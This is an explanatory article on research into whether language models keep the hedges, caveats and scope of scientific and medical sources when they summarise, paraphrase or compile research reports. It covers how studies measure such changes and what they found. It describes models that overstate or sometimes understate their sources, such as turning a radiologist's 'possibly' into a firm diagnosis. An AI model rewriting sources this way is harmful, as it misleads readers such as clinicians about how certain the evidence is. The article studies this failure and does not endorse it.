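# Do language models preserve hedges and uncertainty when they summarise and translate?

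## Hedges, caveats and how a rewrite can change them

Scientific and technical writers usually signal how sure they are of what they report. They write that a drug "may" lower a risk, that data "suggest" a cause, or that a result comes from a small sample. Linguists call softening words such as "may" and "suggest" hedges. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise, paraphrase and translate a great deal of this writing, often for people who will never open the original. Those readers cannot tell when a model has changed "may cause" to "causes". Researchers have begun to test how often this happens, and they disagree about the pattern.

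A constructed example shows how a rewrite can keep or change what the authors meant. Suppose that engineers write this about a new battery coating:

> In the 40 cells we tested, the coating may have slowed capacity loss; we did not test it below freezing.

| Constructed rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|
| Across the 40 cells in our test, the coating possibly slowed capacity loss; we ran no tests below freezing. | Keeps the certainty, along with everything else |
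| In the 40 cells we tested, the coating slowed capacity loss; we did not test it below freezing. | Strengthens the claim |
| The coating may slow capacity loss in lithium-ion batteries; we did not test it below freezing. | Widens the scope from 40 cells to a whole type of battery |
| In the 40 cells we tested, the coating may have slowed capacity loss. | Drops the caveat |

The last two rewrites still contain "may", so anyone who only counted hedges would pass both. But the missing caveat would matter more than a missing "may" to someone choosing a battery for a cold climate.

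Real rewrites go wrong in similar ways. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sentence in a radiology report that listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, among the possible explanations for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 (8B), a small model that anyone can download, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease outright. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might treat a condition that the radiologist had raised only as a possibility.

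### The linguistic terms

Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, counts wording as a hedge if it shows a lack of commitment to the truth of a claim, or a wish not to state that commitment categorically. Examples include "may", "suggests", "possibly" and "it seems likely that". Boosters, such as "clearly", "certainly" and "demonstrates", strengthen the writer's commitment. A word list alone is not enough to identify hedges and boosters. Petrocelli (2024), in *Between Detachment and Commitment*, searched 30 research articles and the matching university press releases for a fixed set of both, but then had to read the hits in context. In "every entrepreneur who could speak conversational English", for instance, "could" expresses ability, not doubt.

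"Could" causes trouble because English uses the same verbs for several kinds of possibility and necessity. Hedges mostly belong to epistemic modality, which concerns what may or must be true given some body of information. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, Julie's car is not in the car park, so she "must have gone home", where "must" marks an inference. *The Use of Epistemic Modality Markers as Hedges in Scientific Research Texts* (Korkmaz, 2022) gives the example "You must fasten your seat belt", where the same verb imposes a duty. Linguists class this as deontic modality.

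Whether someone can truthfully make a hedged claim also depends on what they know at the time. A person who does not know their grandmother's travel plans can truthfully say that perhaps she is in Venezuela, but a cousin who has just heard that the trip is off cannot. Similarly, the "may" in a research paper reflects the evidence the authors had when they wrote it. A rewriter whose job is to report what they wrote should keep the "may", even with later or better information.

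An evidential phrase names the source of a claim, as in "according to the manufacturer". Some languages mark the source in their grammar, with a verb ending or a particle. English relies largely on separate words, which a summariser can cut and still leave a grammatical sentence. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, gives this example: "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory." "Some studies suggest" is an evidential phrase, "may" is a hedge, and "declarative" limits the claim to one kind of memory. Evidential phrases can soften a claim, but some, such as "the trial demonstrates", make it sound firmer than a bare statement would.

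A caveat is a stated limit on a result, such as the sample, the test conditions or what the researchers did not check. It often takes up a whole sentence. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, quote the caveat that more research is needed to find out whether vitamin D prevents bowel cancer or whether people with higher levels are just healthier in general. Caveats in news stories can be much shorter. Coders in the randomised trial *Claims of causality in health news* accepted wording such as "we cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect".

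Scope is the set of people, cases or conditions that a claim covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three kinds of widening in 4,900 model-written summaries:

- A quantified finding becomes a generic, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantity given, such as "parental warmth is protective".
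- A result moves from the past tense, which ties it to the people in the study, into the present.
- A description ("OCD patients benefit from CBT", a form of talking therapy) becomes advice ("CBT should be recommended for OCD patients").

A generic such as "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" does not specify whether it applies to some patients, most or all. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and put the same questions to two chatbots. Each respondent rated how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale. Some conclusions were written as generics, some in the past tense and some with a hedge. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics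 more narrowly than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read them more broadly. The gaps are modest, and respondents saw single sentences without the surrounding articles. Still, the results suggest that a scientist who writes a generic may expect a narrower reading than the public will give it.

In the same survey, 64% of the human respondents chose "This study suggests" as the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, and only 6% chose the bare generic. Many disliked "might" because they found it too vague to convey that anyone had run a study. A rewrite that replaces "suggests" with "might" therefore keeps a hedge but arguably weakens the claim.

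### Why scientists hedge

Hedges are common in scientific prose. In 26 articles from cell and molecular biology, Hyland found about one hedge for every two or three sentences. In a larger collection of 56 articles from eight disciplines, hedges averaged 14.6 per 1,000 words, ranging from 8.2 in electrical engineering to 20 in marketing.

Hyland gives three reasons why academics hedge. The first is precision, since "X may cause Y" is more accurate than "X causes Y" when nobody has settled the question. The second is self-protection. Academic reputations depend on making the strongest claim the evidence allows, and they suffer when a claim turns out to be wrong. The third is respect for readers, who are colleagues and help decide whether a claim is accepted, but would have nothing to judge if it were simply asserted as fact.

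How much a lost hedge matters depends on the motive behind it. Removing a "may" that marks thin evidence deprives readers of information about that evidence, while removing a polite "we would suggest" loses little. The two can look identical on the page, and Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to identify a single motive for a given hedge. Some hesitation carries no information at all. Bakhshi separates markers that ground a claim in identifiable evidence from "performed" hesitancy, which sounds uncertain without conveying real uncertainty. A model that adds cautious phrases to a summary has therefore not necessarily restored the caution of the source.

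Hyland reports that hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines, since textbooks mostly present what a field already accepts. A request to "explain this paper simply" may therefore lead a person or a model to write in a style with fewer hedges.

### Expressed certainty, truth and calibration

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, which is different from whether the claim is true. If later tests confirm that the battery coating works, the rewrite without "may have" will be true, but it will still have misreported how sure the engineers were. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* for tasks such as summarising, where the aim is to report the source and not to correct it. They say a model that extracts clinical notes should preserve the symptoms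 a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge.

Most studies of rewriting don't assess whether the original hedges were justified. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the wording of the original papers, but did not assess whether the papers' conclusions had enough support. Sumner and colleagues also used journal papers as a baseline, though they noted that many of those papers probably contain exaggerations of their own. Under this method, a summary that accurately repeats a paper's overconfident claims counts as faithful.

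A summary that tones a paper down might serve readers better, but only if they can see what was changed. Zahraei and colleagues accept an output that reports the claim intact and adds a separate disclaimer. They count it as a failure when the model changes the claim itself, and in that case a reader cannot tell which doubts are the author's and which the model added.

The baseline is harder to establish when a model writes a report from many documents, because there is no single source sentence to compare against. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, compare each conclusion with all the documents that the report cites. They call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from combined evidence and some of that evidence supports at least part of it, but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. This can happen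 even when every citation is accurate.

Calibration concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas a rewrite needs to convey the author's confidence. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. A model could be perfectly calibrated on medical questions and still delete a radiologist's "possibly", and a badly calibrated one could copy every hedge in the report.

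### Language models, post-training and temperature

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing, so the model's phrasing tends to follow wording that was common there. The prompt is the text that a user supplies, including an instruction such as "summarise this article".

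Developers then put the model through post-training, which shapes how it answers. Zahraei and colleagues traced models through several of its stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred kind more likely. Some models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums. Training on preferences is the stage most likely to affect hedges, because a model may learn to sound decisive if the people or models choosing between answers favour decisive-sounding ones.

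Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. Suppose that after the words "the coating" a model gives "slowed" a probability of 60% and "may" 40%. At temperature 1, the model samples with those probabilities, so about four in ten rewrites keep the hedge. At any other temperature T above zero, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T at 0.5, the chance of "may" falls to 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 31%. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most likely token, so every rewrite loses the hedge, though every rewrite would keep it if "may" were more likely. A low temperature therefore makes the output more repeatable, but it makes the output more faithful only if the faithful wording was already the most likely. People who use a chat website generally cannot see the temperature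 setting, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that OpenAI has not disclosed exact details of ChatGPT's.

### Three views of the problem

One view is that models systematically overstate their sources, so when they change a claim's certainty or scope, they mostly increase it. Peters and Chin-Yee support this view for summaries of single papers, and Singha Roy and colleagues support it for reports drawn from many documents.

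Other researchers find that models can make claims either stronger or weaker. Zahraei and colleagues found that models weaken or even reverse claims that conflict with what they learned in training. For example, a result that the source called "confirmed" can become one that its authors merely "claim".

Rewriting itself may also shift certainty, whether a person or a model does it. In the sample that Sumner and colleagues studied, 21% of journal press releases about correlational research made stronger causal claims than the papers they described. Human translators are known for explicitation, the habit of stating outright what a source left implicit.

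One view is that models systematically overstate claims, and another is that they distort certainty in both directions. These views differ on how often models weaken a claim and in what kinds of text. A third view, that rewriting in general causes these changes, depends on whether models shift certainty more than people do when given the same text and task.

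## How changes in certainty are measured

To test these views, researchers have to judge whether a rewrite sounds more certain than its source, less certain or about the same, and do so for hundreds or thousands of text pairs. They have used five methods: counting hedge words, training a program to score certainty, coding the grammar of conclusions by hand, asking a judge model to compare two texts, and checking a report's conclusions against all the documents it cites. These methods detect different changes, which can partly explain why two studies disagree about models.

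### Counting hedge words

The easiest method is to list hedges and count them before and after the rewrite. A drop suggests that the rewrite sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues used a word list only to describe their source texts. They found 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words in radiology reports and 1.54 in sentences from research papers.

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, tested how well counting hedges matches the certainty readers perceive. Trained annotators rated the certainty of scientific findings from news stories and abstracts on a six-point scale. The number of hedges correlated moderately with the ratings (0.55), explaining about 30% of their variation. One sentence in the data, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses strong doubt but contains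 no word from the hedge list. A statistical model that used only the frequency of each hedge word predicted the ratings of held-out sentences no better than chance.

Counting markers also misses rewrites that replace one marker with another that expresses more certainty. In one of Belem and colleagues' examples, a radiologist wrote that an opacity "could represent" an early pneumonia. After repeatedly paraphrasing this, a model wrote that infiltrates "are suggested by" the opacity, and later that infiltration "is evidenced by" it. The first of these changes replaces one listed hedge with another, so the count stays at one even though the wording is closer to a diagnosis.

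### Trained certainty scorers

Pei and Jurgens then used the annotated findings to fine-tune SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers, to predict the ratings directly. The model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 on the full test set and 0.57 on a random sample of findings.

Annotators also labelled six things that a finding can be certain or uncertain about: a number, an extent, a probability, a condition, the researchers' interpretation, and a suggestion for action. Doubt about a probability ("possibly associated") or a suggestion lowered the overall certainty rating sharply, while doubt about a number ("approximately 250 individuals") hardly lowered it. Dropping "approximately" in a rewrite therefore changes the expressed certainty much less than dropping "possibly", though each lowers a hedge count by one.

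In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) built a data set of 800 pairs to study how reports change scientific findings. Each pair has a finding from a paper and the same finding in a news story or tweet. Crowdworkers with a degree in the field or a related one rated each text on a four-point scale from uncertain to certain. The correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.44. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.20. The best certainty classifier trained on this data had an F1 score of 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

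The amount of change measured depends heavily on how fine the scale is. On a four-point scale, 60% of the pairs changed level between the paper and the report. When Wührl and colleagues merged the "somewhat" levels into their neighbours, only 15% of the certain findings became uncertain and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain. Small changes were more common than large ones, and given the low agreement between raters, some of the small changes are probably noise.

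Another weakness of both scorers is that they rate one text at a time. Belem and colleagues showed the problem by asking two large models to edit a few words in each of 400 scientific findings, making one version sound less certain and another more certain, so they knew which way each score should move. They then ran the scorers on the originals and the edits, after retraining Wührl and colleagues' classifier because the original was not public. They scored each text by subtracting the classifier's probability for "uncertain" from its probability for "certain", which gives a value between −1 and 1. The median score fell by 1.03 for the weakened versions but rose by only 0.04 for the strengthened ones.

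The scorers rated some hedged sentences so close to the maximum that stronger versions could barely score higher. One of Pei and Jurgens's classifiers gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver plays an important part in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. A study that relied on such a scorer could detect most of the weakening but miss much of the strengthening, and so understate any tendency of models to overclaim.

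### Coding the grammar of conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of conclusions rather than their certainty. Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication coded a text as "generalised" if its results contained at least one of the three kinds of broad conclusion (generics, present-tense results and recommendations for action), and as "restricted" if the results stayed quantified, in the past tense and descriptive. The team had registered these criteria in advance. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, applied them to 100 texts, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. This is far higher than the 0.20 among Wührl and colleagues' crowdworkers, probably because the coders were researchers and because tense and quantifiers leave less to personal judgement.

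The study counts widening in two ways. "Overall" overgeneralisation is how many more summaries than sources contain a generalised conclusion. A "specific" overgeneralisation is a summary that contains a generalised conclusion when its own source does not. The overall figure can hide errors that cancel out. Of 200 abstracts, 108 contained a generalised conclusion, as did 105 of the summaries by the model Claude 2. These totals nearly match, even though 10 summaries widened a restricted source and 13 narrowed a generalised one.

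Peters and Chin-Yee report their main comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. When generalised conclusions are common, an odds ratio of five means considerably less than five times as many of them. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 50 of the 100 summaries that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in response to a simple request. The share rose from 20% to 50%, which is 2.5 times as high, while the odds rose from 0.25 (20/80) to 1 (50/50), which is four times as high.

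The yes-or-no code can miss further widening. More than half of the 200 abstracts already counted as generalised, so a summary that widened one of them further would be coded as no change. The code can also be strict. In one of the study's examples of widening, the abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity and the summary said "is associated", and many readers would see little difference.

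The method also doesn't track hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the widened claims often still contained words such as "suggests" and "may". A claim can also lose its hedge without being widened. In the battery example, the rewrite changed "may have slowed" to "slowed", but it is still a past-tense statement about 40 cells, so a coder would classify it as restricted and not flag it.

### Comparing source and rewrite directly

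Belem and colleagues define the change in certainty for one pair of texts as a difference:

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Here c is the expressed certainty of a text, from 0 to 1. A positive δ means that the rewrite strengthened the claim, a negative δ means that it weakened it, and zero means that it kept the certainty of the source. Certainty distortion, or CD, is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It splits into an upward part, CD-↑, and a downward part, CD-↓:

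> CD = CD-↑ + CD-↓

Dividing CD-↑ by CD-↓ gives the strengthening-to-weakening ratio.

Suppose a model rewrites 200 sentences, and 60 become more certain, 30 become less certain and 110 don't change. CD is the share that changed, which is 90/200, or 45%. The upward part is 30% and the downward part is 15%, so the ratio of upward to downward changes is 2. The table compares this model with two other invented ones.

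| Model | Stronger | Weaker | Unchanged | CD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 110 | 45% | 2 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80% | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 196 | 2% | 1 |

Models B and C both have a ratio of 1, meaning that they strengthen and weaken claims equally often, but B changes the certainty of 80% of sentences and C changes 2%. Comparing models therefore requires both the ratio and the share of sentences changed, because a patient whose report lost its "possibly" is not helped by a needless "possibly" in someone else's. The ratio is also less stable than the share. With 60 stronger and 30 weaker rewrites, the ratio is 2, but chance alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.1.

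#### How the judge works

Nobody can measure c directly from a text, so Belem and colleagues estimate δ by having a judge model, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4-mini, compare the source with the rewrite. The model receives them as "Text A" and "Text B", with no sign of which is the source. They ask it which text communicates its main finding more confidently, and instruct it to reason step by step before picking one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B. They then convert the answer to a number from −2 (source clearly more certain) to 2 (rewrite clearly more certain).

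Judge models can favour a text because of its position, so the judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The two answers are then combined.

| First order | Reversed order | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite clearly more certain | Rewrite clearly more certain | 2 |
| Rewrite clearly more certain | Rewrite slightly more certain | 1, the milder answer |
| Rewrite slightly more certain | Source slightly more certain | 0, a tie |

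Verdicts from the two orders conflicted for 7% to 13% of paraphrases of scientific findings and 10% to 18% of newspaper-style rewrites, depending on which model had written the text. To check whether these cases should count as ties, Belem and colleagues gave them to a stronger model, GPT-5.1. It judged half of them to be ties, 11% weakening and 4% strengthening, and gave conflicting verdicts on most of the rest. Counting conflicts as ties therefore hides slightly more weakening than strengthening, but even where 15% of pairs conflict, it misclassifies only a little over 2% of all pairs.

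#### How often the judge errs

An earlier version of the judge, with three possible answers, was given the same kind of test as the trained scorers, on 100 edited pairs of each type. It caught 99 of the weakened versions and 91 of the strengthened ones, so it largely avoided the ceiling that the scorers had hit. It did worse on pairs meant to be equal in certainty, calling 62 of them ties, reporting strengthening in 9 and weakening in 4, and giving inconsistent answers on the other 25. Belem and colleagues read more than 60 inconsistent cases and found that the judge's answers often described the difference as minimal but still chose one version as more certain.

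These error rates allow a rough correction of the 200-rewrite example. If the judge produced the counts for model A and erred as often as in the test, with inconsistent answers treated as ties, the true counts would be about 54 stronger and 25 weaker, rather than 60 and 30. CD would fall from 45% to about 40%, and the ratio would stay close to 2. False alarms at this rate matter far more when CD is low. A model that never changed certainty would still show a CD of 13%, with most of the false changes recorded as stronger. The correction is only illustrative, because the final judge has a different prompt and real rewrites are subtler than deliberate edits.

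Some of the judge's individual scores also look doubtful. A radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model simplified this to say it is difficult to determine whether there is fluid. The judge scored the simplification as clearly more certain, although both sentences leave the question open.

#### The comparison with people

Belem and colleagues then compared the final judge with human readers. They selected 240 pairs from the paraphrasing and newspaper tasks and recruited 138 American adults with at least an undergraduate degree. They excluded nine for failing an attention check, leaving the screen for too long or clicking through uniformly, so 129 remained. Each person compared 20 pairs on the judge's five-point scale, again without knowing which text was the source.

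The participants often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict.

There was no agreed answer to check against, so the researchers used a consensus. For each participant, they averaged everyone else's ratings and measured how closely that participant's ranking of the pairs matched the average. The mean correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.34 for a single person and 0.47 for the judge. Ignoring ties, this means a typical person puts any two pairs in the same order as the consensus about 67% of the time, and the judge does so about 74% of the time. The retrained scorer did worse than the judge, by 0.16 on average.

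With an alpha of 0.25, readers disagree too often for the verdict on any single rewrite to be treated as fact. If one reader thinks a claim was strengthened and another does not, it is not clear that the model made a mistake. The low agreement also weakens small comparisons, such as a gap of two or three points in CD between two models. The level of CD is hard to interpret too, because random errors make some unchanged pairs look like shifts, which raises the figure.

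Averages over many people and many pairs are much more reliable than individual ratings. The 129 participants rated 20 pairs each, which gave every pair about 11 ratings. If the disagreement is mostly random, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of an average of 11 ratings at nearly 0.8, even when the reliability of a single rating is only 0.25. Random errors also go in both directions, so they pull the ratio of strengthening to weakening towards 1. A ratio well above 1 is therefore hard to explain by noise alone.

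Agreement may also be low because many rewrites barely differ from their source in certainty, and small differences are hard to label consistently. When three of the researchers labelled 150 of the deliberately edited pairs, their kappa was about 0.74 for the weakened and strengthened versions but 0.22 for the versions meant to be equally certain. Pei and Jurgens reached an alpha of 0.67 with trained annotators and sentences chosen to cover a wide range of certainty.

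A bias shared by the judge and the public would be more serious. If both rate brisk newspaper prose as confident regardless of what it claims, the judge's mistake will match the consensus and be counted as correct. Outperforming a single untrained reader is also weak evidence that the judge is accurate, and the judge had the advantage of combining two answers where each person gave one.

#### What counts as a change

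CD counts a slight shift the same as a large one. For newspaper-style rewrites, CD ranged from 44% to 75% across the five main models Belem and colleagues tested. When they counted only the pairs the judge had marked "clearly", the range fell to 4–16%. Most of the distortion this method detects is therefore slight, at least in the judge's view. The direction of the shift stayed the same under the stricter rule in four of the five models, with ratios between 1.4 and 1.8.

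Replacing the judge with the retrained scorer also lowered the totals. CD for paraphrases of scientific findings fell from 38–64% to 25–36%. The differences between tasks and between scientific and medical text remained. The ranking of OpenAI's own models also held, which makes it less likely that the ranking simply reflected a bias in the judge towards models from the same company.

The judge is asked only about confidence in the main finding, so it can answer "no clear difference" even when a rewrite extends a result from 40 cells to all batteries or leaves out the sentence about freezing. Belem and colleagues validated the method only for pairs of sentences that express the same claim. For whole abstracts and reports, they added a step that matches each claim or sentence to its counterpart before comparing certainty, but they have not yet checked that version against human ratings.

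### Checking a conclusion against many documents

Singha Roy and colleagues built a pipeline called SmoothScore to detect claim smoothing in the reports of research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. Language models carry out all five of its steps.

1. **Extract the claims.** A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It must copy each one with its hedges, conditions and stated scope. In one example, a report compares two ways of generating images. One treats a picture as a string of tokens, like words. The other, diffusion, starts from random noise and gradually removes it. The report concludes that the token approach "appears more promising".
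2. **Collect evidence twice.** One pass reads every document that the report cites and extracts findings that support the claim. A second, sceptical pass reads the same documents for findings that contradict or limit it. Each item comes with an exact quotation and a rating of its strength.
3. **Find the aspects.** For each claim, a model lists the issues on which the documents bear, such as performance or cost, and merges duplicates.
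4. **Sort the evidence by aspect.** Findings on the same issue go together whichever side they favour. In the image example, the supporting pass found that people preferred pictures from Emu3, a token-based model, to those from a diffusion model called SDXL. The sceptical pass found an automatic test in Emu3's own paper on which SDXL scored higher. Both go under performance.
5. **Score the claim.** A stronger model, GPT-5, reads the claim with the sorted evidence and decides how much rewriting it would take to make the claim faithful.

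| Score | Smallest repair that would make the claim faithful |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the rest |
| 3 | Change the scope, strength or comparison, but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. The judge has to consider how much the claim asserts, not just count the items for and against it, because one sound counterexample refutes "X always works" but a few failures do not refute "X can work". SmoothScore can therefore catch a lost condition or an inflated scope even if every hedge is in place, which is an advantage over the sentence-level methods.

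The first step may introduce an error. The model is instructed to strip phrases such as "according to" and "studies show" from each claim because they concern sourcing. But if a report attributes a conclusion to one group's experiments, removing that attribution gives the judge a firmer statement than the one in the report.

To check the final scores, two members of the team independently rated 73 claims with the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written them. They gave identical scores to 58% of the claims and came within one point on 96%. The judge matched the first annotator exactly on 56% and within one point on 93%. The paper reports two different pairs of alpha values, 0.64 for the two people and 0.62 for the judge in one place, and 0.71 and 0.68 in another. In both pairs, the judge agrees with a human rater almost as closely as a second person using the same rubric does.

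Agreement is weaker on high scores, which matter most. Of the claims that the judge scored 3 or higher ("material"), the first annotator scored only 62% that high and rated the rest minor or absent. Average scores also depend on the judge. For reports by one OpenAI system, the 73-claim sample averaged 1.71 with GPT-5 as judge, 1.96 with the first annotator and 2.88 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, every judge ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order. SmoothScore thus looks more reliable for ranking systems than for estimating what share of their claims is smoothed.

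Singha Roy and colleagues tested the evidence passes separately. They gave two agents the extracted evidence and asked them to revise their reports. A model then graded the revised reports against criteria that experts had written for another benchmark. The scores rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, from 68.3 and 64.4. Revision without the added evidence raised them by only 0.4 and 1.1 points. The passes evidently find material that improves a report, but the test does not show that they find everything bearing on a given claim.

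SmoothScore can show how often agents overstate the evidence, but not how often they understate it. A report that says "may" where ten trials agree could score 1, because nothing in the evidence contradicts it. The results therefore can't give a ratio of strengthening to weakening, or count against the view that models distort in both directions.

### Turning probability words into numbers and back

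A change in certainty would be easy to calculate if each hedge had a fixed numerical value. Psychologists have asked people for such values since the 1960s, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several of their surveys into a lookup table. In one survey, people gave "likely" an average probability of 0.72. In another, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.55 to 0.85. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review of 20 studies and 52 expressions, which found that different groups of people broadly agree on most of the expressions, but notably not on "possible".

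People's readings of a word vary a good deal around these averages. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. When two events are equally common, they read it as a higher probability for the one with worse consequences. "Likely" may therefore mean one probability for a complication of surgery and another for a shower of rain, but a table that assigns each word a fixed number would treat them as equal.

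Converting numbers back into words is also difficult. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses published averages for 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to choose hedges that fit a model's confidence in its own answers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine models could choose suitable words unaided. They simulated each forecast as a list of 100 probabilities, varying the most likely value and how tightly the list clustered around it. Each model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

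The researchers scored the models' word choices from 0 to 1, based on whether they used stronger words for higher values, with a penalty for phrases that a model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty, and no other model did better on either. Using a different measure of spread raised its certainty score to 0.57. Giving the models the two summary figures directly did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words, not reading the data. Many scientific hedges resemble the certainty task. For example, "the data suggest" conveys how good the evidence is and has no obvious entry in a probability table.

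*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier work in which models assigned roughly human-like numbers to probability words, but their own beliefs about a statement distorted those numbers far more than people's beliefs distort theirs. A model judge that scored each text separately could therefore give higher certainty scores to claims it already believes. Comparing two versions of the same claim should reduce this problem, since the same belief affects both readings.

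## The view that models systematically overstate their sources

Those who hold this view claim that models' errors lean towards firmer and broader conclusions, not that models overstate every source. A consistent lean would leave someone who read a hundred summaries too confident about the whole field, whereas errors that went equally in both directions would mislead that reader only about particular papers.

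Peters and Chin-Yee call the tendency to overstate sources a "generalization bias" and compare it with the gender, racial and political biases that models can pick up from their training text. Belem and colleagues found that sentences rewritten by models similarly tend to sound more certain than the originals, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that research agents often draw firmer conclusions than their sources allow. The three teams measured different things, on different texts and mostly different models, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any one result.

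### Broader claims in summaries of papers

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 research abstracts, taking the 25 most recent as of December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four were general medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four covered science more broadly, such as *Nature*. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and three of the models also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles. The six newest models, tested in March 2025, summarised only the medical abstracts.

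Across all ten models, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were twice the odds for the original abstracts. The models differed greatly, as the results for the six newest show. The table's odds ratios combine all the prompts each model received, while the counts come from a plain request to summarise. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had only restricted conclusions, which a model could widen, and 20 had a generalised conclusion, which it could narrow.

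| Model | Odds ratio, summaries against abstracts | Widened (of 80) | Narrowed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 39 | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 9.0 | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 3.2 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 2.4 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 (not significant) | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.3 (not significant) | 14 | 3 |

With the plain request, 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts. The odds ratio of 39 is imprecise (95% interval roughly 18 to 85), but even 18 would be a very large effect.

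The raw counts are somewhat biased towards the view because four times as many abstracts could be widened as narrowed, so rates are a fairer comparison. LLaMA 3.3 widened 89% of the abstracts it could have widened and narrowed 10% of those it could have narrowed. For ChatGPT-4o, the rates were 60% and 15%. The two rates were close for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 18% and 15%, and fairly close for ChatGPT-4.5, at about 33% and 25%. Only 20 abstracts could be narrowed, so each one changes the narrowing rate by five percentage points, which is too coarse to show whether these last two models widen at a higher rate than they narrow.

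Among the four older models, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 had odds ratios of about 2.6, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore count six of the ten models as overgeneralising. One of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, is doubtful because its p-value was 0.047, and the team's stated threshold, which allowed for running several analyses, was 0.025.

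The lack of a significant difference between Claude's summaries and the abstracts does not establish that the summaries were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet widened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and raised the share of generalised conclusions from 20% to 40%. Its odds ratio was almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a fivefold increase in the odds. There is stronger evidence that the older Claude 2 was faithful, since it narrowed slightly more abstracts than it widened.

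LLaMA 3.3 widened the conclusion of a diabetes trial when it summarised the abstract. According to the abstract, weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving their glycaemic control. This leaves out the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26 weeks over which the benefit was shown, and it adds a claim about safety that is not in the quoted conclusion.

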